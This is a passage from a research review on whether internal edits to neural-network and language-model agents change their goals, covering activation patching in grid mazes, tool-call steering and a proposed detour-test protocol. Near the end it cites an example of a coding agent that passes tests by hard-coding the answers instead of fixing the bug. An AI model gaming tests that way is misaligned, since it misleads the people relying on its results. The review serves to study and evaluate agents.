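The researchers made ten random grids for each combination of five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, where 0 is an open room and 1 is a maze without loops. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

An agent that chooses the correct move 66.6% of the time can still fail to reach the goal in most runs. The step limit was one and a half times the length of the shortest route. Suppose the goal is ten steps along a corridor, so the limit is 15, and every wrong move is a step back. If errors are independent, an agent that moves correctly 95% of the time arrives within the limit in 97% of runs, while one with 66.6% accuracy arrives in only about 11%.

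An edited agent that missed its target in nine out of ten such mazes could therefore be doing as well as the unedited agent does with a real goal. The densest mazes, like the mouse's, also offer no second route. Densities between 0.2 and 0.8 are more useful because they leave room for detours and the agent's moves there were right 84% to 95% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or success in 300 pairs of grids. The swap is a relocation test, and the unedited agent did about as well on it as on the original grids.

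Grids that hide distant squares would help distinguish a false belief from a new goal, but GPT-OSS-20B did badly in them. It ran into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, didn't run into walls but made the other mistakes. Newer models may do better, but an experimenter would have to check that before using one for this test.

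### Fetching a key, and fetching one for nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were on a shortest route. This shows that the agent can take a necessary intermediate step, but the test was easier than if the agent had to work out the rule itself, because the prompt explained the rule and told it to get the key before going to the door.

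The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

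The Heist network also collected keys it didn't need, but it learned to do this in a game where keys opened locks. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If an experimenter edited the agent to target the key in the two-route grids and it then took the key 80% of the time, the edit would have raised that rate by only about 13 percentage points. A symbol with no such associations would make a better target.

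### Right on the wrong map

An agent can also make a wrong move because it has misread the grid. To look for such cases, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Given these activations and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right for about 70% of squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but it often missed walls.

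The researchers then worked out the shortest routes on the decoded map and defined

recovery = (moves wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map) / (moves wrong on the real grid)

Recovery averaged 57.9% across the five grid sizes, meaning that more than half of the agent's mistakes would have been sensible moves if the decoded map had been accurate. The table gives the results by wall density.

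| Wall density | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Recovery is a useful idea for edited agents, because a detour that fails on the real grid might be a good route on the map the agent is using. But the 57.9% figure is easy to overinterpret. In the 11 × 11 grids, about 16 of every 100 moves were wrong on the real grid, and about 12 of those 16 were right on the decoded map. About 23 of every 100 were wrong on the decoded map, and about 19 of those 23 were right on the real grid. So when a move was right on only one of the two grids, it was more often the real one. Some of the errors in the map must come from the probe rather than the agent.

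Recovery is also lowest in dense mazes, where detours matter most. Because the probe decodes walls poorly, low recovery there could mean that the agent represented the walls correctly but failed to plan around them, or that it had the walls wrong and the probe did not detect the error.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by an overlapping team, tested the same model in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. It describes three clear cases of the first kind, in which the model moved into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. An agent can thus fail an obstacle test even though it has noticed the obstacle and still has the same goal.

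### Activations from a grid with the goal moved

Arghal and colleagues also edited the model by patching between a 7 × 7 grid and a second version with the goal or the agent on a different square. They used only pairs of grids where the correct moves differed and the unedited agent chose correctly in both.

They patched at the text of the whole grid, at just the changed squares, and at the markers before and after the model's reasoning. Patching one layer at a time changed the agent's move in 0 of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once changed the move only at the grid's text or at the last piece of text before the answer. In 144 control runs where both versions called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged.

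Patching at the grid's text succeeds because a square in the text can influence later text only through its own activations. If the patch copies these from the second version in every layer, and the rest of the text is the same, the model goes on to compute exactly what it would have computed from the second version. The edit therefore amounts to showing the model a different grid. Patching just before the answer is no closer to editing a goal, because the model computes its answer from the activations at that point, and copying them all copies the answer.

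The patch also worked the same way whether the researchers had moved the goal or the agent. Being wrong about its own position does not give an agent a new goal. Both patches replace what the agent has read, as with the misinformed planner.

A detour test would provide no new information here. If the patch is equivalent to a different grid, the patched agent will get around a wall exactly as often as the unedited agent does when the goal really is on the new square, so its score for blocked layouts would be 1 by construction. The experimenter would also need a new recording after every move, because the agent's position in the text changes.

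Patching the instructions would come closer to giving the agent a new goal. The prompt tells the agent to go to the square marked G, and an experimenter could copy in activations from a prompt that names another symbol. Patching every layer at once would again be equivalent to rewriting the prompt, but it would change the task and leave the map alone. A language model agent gets its task by reading the prompt, so replacing the task description can change its goal.

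The reason single-layer patches failed is less clear. The researchers concluded that the information is spread across layers, so a probe can read it in one layer but an edit there has little effect. They tested only three layers, and a patch in one of them leaves information from the original grid in the earlier layers.

### The pull of written reasoning

Unlike the maze and Sokoban networks, language model agents write text and then read it back. Okcu and colleagues found that this text has far more influence on the next move than the activations they edited. Adding a steering vector for a chosen move over the last 12 or so tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning switched the model to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random vector of equal length. Replacing all the activations over those tokens in one layer with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of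 cases at the best layer.

The researchers then changed the text instead of the activations. They paired the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move, and made the model answer immediately. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. Even the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was enough to make the model favor the borrowed move.

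Adding one sentence stating that the second-choice move was correct also usually switched the answer. The answer switched every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more.

These edits change the agent's move but not its goal. The borrowed reasoning fits a different situation, but the agent often follows it even though it can see the real grid, so its behavior resembles a redirected reflex.

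The result also matters for edits to activations. An edit might make the model write once that it is heading for a new square. If the agent keeps its earlier text, it may continue heading there after the edit ends because it reads its own words. An experimenter could check for this by deleting the earlier reasoning between moves and seeing whether the agent still goes to that square.

### An edit that later steps build on

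Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, applied the logic of a relocation test to a calculation. They trained a language model to read a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a value of 0 or 1 that depends on the order of the moves. Some moves flip this value and others leave it unchanged.

The researchers changed the value inside the model, for example from 0 to 1, without changing the written text. If the edit changed the state the model works from, a move that flips the value should now give 0 and any other move should give 1. An edit that only pushes the model towards writing 1 would give 1 after either kind of move.

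The model's next value followed the edited state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. The edit therefore behaved like a change of state rather than a push towards one answer.

A common type of steering vector had nearly as good immediate results, producing the intended next value 64% of the time in one version of the task. But most of its effect on the activations lay outside the part the researchers identified as holding the state. In two language tasks, effective steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt. Steering at the natural size did very little, and so did copying the natural activations into a single layer. This fits the 0 of 456 in the grids and suggests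 that a vector strong enough to redirect a language model may do so in a way the model never uses on its own.

### Choosing another tool

Many language model agents act by calling tools, such as programs that search for flights or issue refunds. A tool is usually a means to something else, so changing which tool the agent calls is closer to changing its move than changing its goal.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors. With 15 invented tools, steering made eight models name the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 possible switches from one tool to another. Without the edit, they named it at most 1% of the time.

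The edit in the last layer affects only the first token the model writes. Four of the tools had names that began with "get", and no model of this size switched from one of them to another, such as from get_weather to get_news. The names start the same way, so the edit had nothing to change. In the last layer, at least, it worked like a vector that favours a word. In the middle layers of three models, the edit switched more calls than a vector built only to favour the tool's name, so it seems to affect the choice of tool itself there.

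After a switch, some models also filled in the details that the new tool required. The models did much the same when the researchers simply supplied the new tool's name. The name alone may be enough to produce a suitable call, so the filled-in details do not necessarily show the start of a new plan.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, September 2026) looked at the earlier decision of whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. Li and Li edited activations when a detector predicted a particular kind of mistake, and recorded which of the four actions the model chose instead.

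In Phi-3.5-mini, the edit corrected 107 decisions and made 52 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 55. Those 52 were more than half of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to. Another 46 decisions changed from one wrong action to another, which the net gain doesn't count. The edit worked better in Qwen3-8B. Of 87 cases where the model called a tool but should have declined, 38 changed to declining, 14 changed to another wrong action and 35 stayed the same. None of the model's correct decisions changed, but the edit was applied to only six of them.

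An edit that makes a model ask a question instead of calling a tool can help or harm the user. For example, when a user asks for flights without naming a departure city, the edited model helps by asking for the city instead of inventing one. When another user asks about a flight's status, which the available tool can't look up, the edited model asks for a flight number, although it should decline. When a third user gives all the details, the edited model asks an unnecessary question instead of searching.

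Li and Li don't show whether such a change carries through to a completed task. Their experiments stop at the choice of action and never run a tool, and they say that even their best result covers only this choice.

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing a completed task, using 20 multi-step airline service tasks. Before every tool call, they compared the model's activations with each tool's average. If the nearest tool wasn't the one the model had chosen, a program usually switched the call to the nearest tool. The number of completed tasks fell from 11 to 5 in one model and rose from 10 to 11 in another, and none of the differences across five models was statistically significant. The program changed the calls from outside the model and added nothing to its activations. The researchers note that steering a model during such a task remains untested.

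### Removing the first means

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to give a language model agent a new target by an internal edit and then remove its first means of reaching it. Existing studies supply parts of such a test. Wu and colleagues deleted the requested tool from the list given to unedited models, and three models named another listed tool for 10, 12 and 13 of 15 requests. They were studying what the activations predict, so their results don't show whether the replacement tool would have fulfilled the request.

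Work on robots has come closer to editing a goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words in scenes with several possible tasks. In four networks, editing one layer could restore the instructed task. But they built the edit from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, and they didn't test whether it could override a competing instruction or whether its effect would last if a route was blocked.

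A tool test could use an online shop. The user asks to exchange an order, and the edit is meant to make the agent refund the user instead. Two tools can issue a refund, one directly and the other by cancelling the order. The experimenter first confirms that the edited agent uses the direct tool, then removes it. If the edit gave the agent the goal of refunding the user, the agent should cancel the order. If the edit only made the agent more likely to call the direct tool, it might go back to arranging the exchange or try to call the removed tool.

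The names of the tools could confound this test, because a vector that favours "refund" may also favour "cancel". The experimenter could give the remaining tools neutral names, describe what each does, and swap the descriptions between trials. An agent pushed towards a name would then choose the wrong tool half the time. The unedited agent should get the same list with a plain request for the money back, to measure how often an agent succeeds when it is given the goal directly. A trial should count as a success only if the money is returned, since calling the right tool with the wrong order number would not refund the user.

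## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody has yet run the refund test on a language model agent, and the other cases also have gaps. The table compares what researchers edited in each case with what they changed in the agent's environment.

| Agent | What the edit changed | Start or target moved | Usual route or means removed | Alternative available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
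| Rats with electrodes | Whether a full rat seeks food | Yes, food came from a new bar or maze | Means changed, but nothing blocked | Yes, the new bar | Learned the new means, refused a different food |
| Flies | Direction to walk in | Starting headings varied | No | No obstacle | Two laser positions gave headings 166° apart |
| Maze network | Where the network registers cheese | Yes, every free square in turn | No | No, one path to each square | Strong effect near the usual path, weak effect far from it |
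| Key-collecting network | Which key it takes first, or which arms it enters | Objects shuffled across arms for the second edit, probably not for the first | No | No obstacle | Green key in 94% of runs; avoided clamped arms whatever they held |
| Sokoban network and maze-writing transformers | Plan, or map of openings | Sokoban levels in eight orientations | Only inside the network | Yes, a longer path in Sokoban | Sokoban agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of levels, to its usual targets; one transformer used an added opening in 35% of trials |
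| Two-route network | Preferred route | No | No | Yes, equally short | Upper route rose from 43% to 82% with one vector and didn't rise with another |
| Language model agent | Record of where the goal or the agent is | Yes | No | Not tested | Patching one layer never changed the move; patching every layer could |

None of the seven combined a new target, a real obstacle, an open detour and a comparison with the agent's ordinary goal.

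### Edits and obstacles in separate trials

The rat experiments come closest to a detour test of a changed goal. Electrical stimulation gave a full rat something to seek, the rat had to learn a new way to get it, and researchers compared the result with ordinary hunger. But the rat learned to press a bar without having lost a route it was already using. A more direct test would teach a stimulated rat to use two bars and then disconnect the one it prefers.

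In three other cases, researchers ran both halves of the test, the edit and the obstacle, but on different trials. Flies turned back after the bar jumped, but the researchers reported no jumps while the laser was setting the flies' direction. The Sokoban network was observed planning round real walls only in trials without an edit. The language model agent got round walls and fetched keys, but the patching experiments recorded only its next move. Combining the halves would sometimes take little extra work, as with the flies.

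The maze network has a new target and the best comparison, since the researchers also put real cheese on the target squares, but it has no second path. Sokoban has detours but no new target. The blog post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls re-targeting infeasible in that environment, probably because the aim in every level is to get the boxes onto the marked squares. Even the edit suggested earlier, marking an empty square as a target, would be closer to giving the agent a false belief about the level than a new aim.

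### What the edits followed

A single edit led to different moves from different positions in the maze network, the Sokoban network and the flies with a stimulated goal signal. By contrast, stimulating a fly's turning signal made the fly turn to the same side from nearly any heading, and the two-route vector made "up" more likely even where the agent had to go down.

The flies' speed is further evidence that the stimulation changed their goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that flies with a stimulated goal signal walked forward faster when they faced the predicted direction, as flies do when they are on course. A forced turn wouldn't obviously make them walk faster, although flies may walk faster whenever they aren't turning.

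Most of the edits changed how the agent responded to a particular location or direction. The clamped channel in the maze network marks one part of the picture, and the zeroed arms in the key game stayed unattractive whatever they held. Only the rats clearly pursued a kind of thing, food, since they pressed whichever bar delivered it. The constant that sent the key-collecting network to the green key might also have made it seek a kind of object, but this is untested.

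The layer where the edit is made also matters. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of the thesis on the key-collecting network, reports that probes' accuracy at identifying the current target peaked at 99.3% in the third layer and fell to 20.4% in the last, no better than guessing. An edit near the output therefore has little information about the target left to change. An edit near the input may make the network mistake one object for another, since some single channels in the first layer detect a blue or red key with over 90% accuracy.

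The flies and the mouse fit this pattern, since the flies' goal signals come before their turning signals, and the mouse's cheese signals come before its signals for moving up. The language model also fits, since the patches that worked replaced either information from its input or its answer. The middle of the network is therefore the natural place to look for a target, though a few small systems are too little evidence for a general rule.

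An edit can also leave the old goal in place. When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated one part of the fly's goal region, activity fell in the rest, most of all in the parts furthest away. They suggest that this suppression keeps the fly to one goal at a time. The maze network lacks such suppression, or has a much weaker form of it. Mini and colleagues added their vector for the top-right corner while subtracting their cheese vector, and both edits took effect. If the two attractions are that separate, strengthening one needn't weaken the other, and an edited mouse may miss its target because the corner still attracts it.

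Some edits had no effect. Besides the failures in the table, subtracting the maze network's corner vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. These are not failed detour tests, because if an edit has no effect in an open layout, there is no new target to put behind a wall.

### A protocol in six steps

The gaps suggest running the tests in order of effort, starting with the easiest trials. The experimenter should first settle on the edit and its strength, using layouts that won't appear in the test. Poupart and colleagues did this for their grid by choosing each strength on separate validation data.

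1. *Ability of the unedited agent.* Measure the real-goal rate and the unedited rate, as in the score for blocked layouts, on every layout planned for the later steps. This removes the explanations that the edited agent fails because it can't handle such layouts, or succeeds because it would have gone to that square anyway. The routes should be equally long in both comparisons. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent's accuracy fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps, so a long detour may defeat an agent that has no trouble with walls.
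2. *Relocation.* Start the agent on every side of the target. This removes a fixed push in one direction. If the edited target is an object, move the object as well, which removes an attraction to the place where it used to be.
3. *Visible block.* Close the route that the edited agent took in the open layout, and leave another that is equally short. This removes a fixed sequence of moves and values that the agent learned for the old layout. The open route should be on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half, to remove a habit of turning one way at walls.
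4. *Block met on the way.* Let the wall appear, or come into view, only after the agent has set off. This removes a route that the agent chose at the start and would follow regardless.
5. *Dead end.* Start the agent in a pocket that it can leave only by moving away from the target. This removes any rule that always takes the step closest to the target, which the earlier steps may not do.
6. *Changed means.* Take away the kind of action the agent has been using and leave a different one that works. This removes an attraction to the action itself, such as pressing a certain bar or calling a certain tool.

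Blocking the path partway through a trial adds nothing to the test if the agent is a network that has no memory and sees the whole maze. When the wall appears, the network receives the same picture as in a trial that starts on the agent's current square with the wall already there. Blocking the path mid-trial is useful for animals, the Sokoban network and language model agents, because they can carry an old plan forward.

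It may also be the hardest step for a language model. In partly hidden grids, GPT-OSS-20B still made the same mistakes when Arghal and colleagues gave it its full history and raised its reasoning effort. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next move and rarely about earlier ones. An edited model that walks back into a known dead end may therefore just be making a mistake it also makes when pursuing an ordinary goal.

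This map would serve for the dead end, with # for wall:

```
. . . . . .
. # # # . .
. . S # T .
. # # # . .
. . . . . .
```

The target T is two squares east of the start S, but the shortest route takes ten steps. The first four steps lead away from T and increase the straight-line distance from 2 squares to √20 ≈ 4.5. The experimenter can close the top row in half the trials and the bottom row in the other half, so no single sequence of turns works every time.

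An agent is unlikely to get out of the dead end by luck. Suppose it usually steps towards T or pushes against the wall, and steps away only one time in ten. With a limit of 15 steps, it would reach T in fewer than one run in a thousand. The relocation trials are much easier to pass by accident, which is a reason to report a score for each of the six test steps instead of an average. An agent that scores near 1 until the dead end and near 0 there probably has a target but approaches it by a short-sighted rule.

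The protocol can't distinguish the planner from the misinformed planner. Doing so requires changing the value of the ordinary goal, as in Dickinson's experiments with spoiled food.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising for that goal.

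In some of their counterexamples, the agent's choices can't affect whether it reaches the goal. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random wandering works as well as the best strategy, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it was seeking the black hole. A detour test avoids this by using layouts where most sequences of moves fail to reach the target within the step limit.

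They also object that such measures can confuse wanting a goal with being able to reach it. They acknowledge that a method by Everitt and colleagues could help, since it first estimates an agent's abilities and then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. The protocol's first step has the same purpose.

The harder objection is that it is unclear how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. Rajcic and Søgaard make the general point that it is hard to distinguish an agent directed at a state described by *n* propositions from one directed at a state described by those *n* and one more.

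Passing a detour test doesn't show which feature of the target the agent seeks, but moving the target can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the target has always been yellow, edible and in the corner. The mouse could be seeking any one of these features or any combination, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 descriptions. If the mouse follows the cheese out of the corner, three remain: yellow, edible, or both. Offering yellow plastic and white cheese would separate those. A mouse that seeks yellow things should choose the plastic, one that seeks edible things should choose the cheese, and one that needs both features has no reason to choose either. There is always another feature to vary, so the experimenter should state which ones the test separated.

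Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an agent would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But this failure on raw weights is weak evidence about activations, and researchers have found and edited a signal for the cheese in the maze network. In any case, a detour test doesn't depend on where or how a network stores its target.

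Their broader claim is that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not the system alone. Much of this is right, and it applies to the word "goal" in any report of a passed test. It doesn't apply in the same way to the result itself. If an agent reaches B in 90 of 100 blocked layouts with the edit and in 10 without it, that difference doesn't depend on a theory of goals. The network and the layouts are otherwise the same, so the difference must come from the edit or from chance.

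Going further would require strong theoretical assumptions. Arghal and colleagues cite a result showing that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the experimenter can design its environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather observe agents in simulations and look at features such as persistence without assuming inner goals. A detour test reported as a set of success rates is similar to this approach.

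### Different policies with the same score

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) uses the word equifinality in another sense, for a problem in evaluating agents. Two agents can earn the same score with different policies, so the score alone doesn't show how they earned it. In one of the paper's examples, two coding agents pass every test, but one fixed the bug and the other hard-coded the answers to the tests.

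They state the problem formally. Let *M* be the score, *φ* the property of interest, and *π*₁ and *π*₂ two policies. If

*M*(*π*₁) = *M*(*π*₂) but *φ*(*π*₁) ≠ *φ*(*π*₂)

then the score doesn't identify the property. They therefore want a behavioural test *B* that gives different results whenever the property differs:

*φ*(*π*₁) ≠ *φ*(*π*₂) ⇒ *B*(*π*₁) ≠ *B*(*π*₂)

For edited agents, *M* could be the success rate on the original route and *φ* the way the agent chooses its moves. The five agents in the worked example all have the same *M*, but the protocol, which serves as *B*, distinguishes most of them.

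The same argument applies to the protocol, because a success rate on detours is also a score. An agent with a stored answer for every layout in the test would match a planner, just as the dishonest coding agent matches the honest one. No finite set of layouts can meet Cherep and colleagues' condition for every possible policy. Using new layouts and choosing the edit in advance both make it less likely that stored answers explain the agent's success.

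It also helps to record the agent's whole sequence of actions, as Cherep and colleagues recommend, rather than only its arrivals. In de Cothi's arena, the action sequences pointed to the successor agent. In a blocked layout, the experimenter can note the agent's first move, whether it enters the dead end, and how soon it turns back.

Their survey of earlier work describes a simple controller that moves a robot's legs in a fixed rhythm, without using its sensors, and can rival trained controllers on standard walking tests. When the sensors become noisy, the trained controllers do much worse, while the fixed-rhythm controller performs as before. An agent can therefore succeed under a disturbance without adjusting to anything. A detour test avoids this problem only if the old moves would fail. To check this, the experimenter should record the agent's moves in the open layout, replay them in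 the blocked one, and confirm that they no longer reach the target.

Cherep and colleagues also describe a tool that intercepts web pages and alters details such as prices and ratings before an agent sees them. If a similar tool could remove a button, researchers could use ordinary websites to test how an agent responds when the means to its goal change. For example, they could show an agent edited to seek refunds two versions of a shop's page that differ only in whether they have a refund button.
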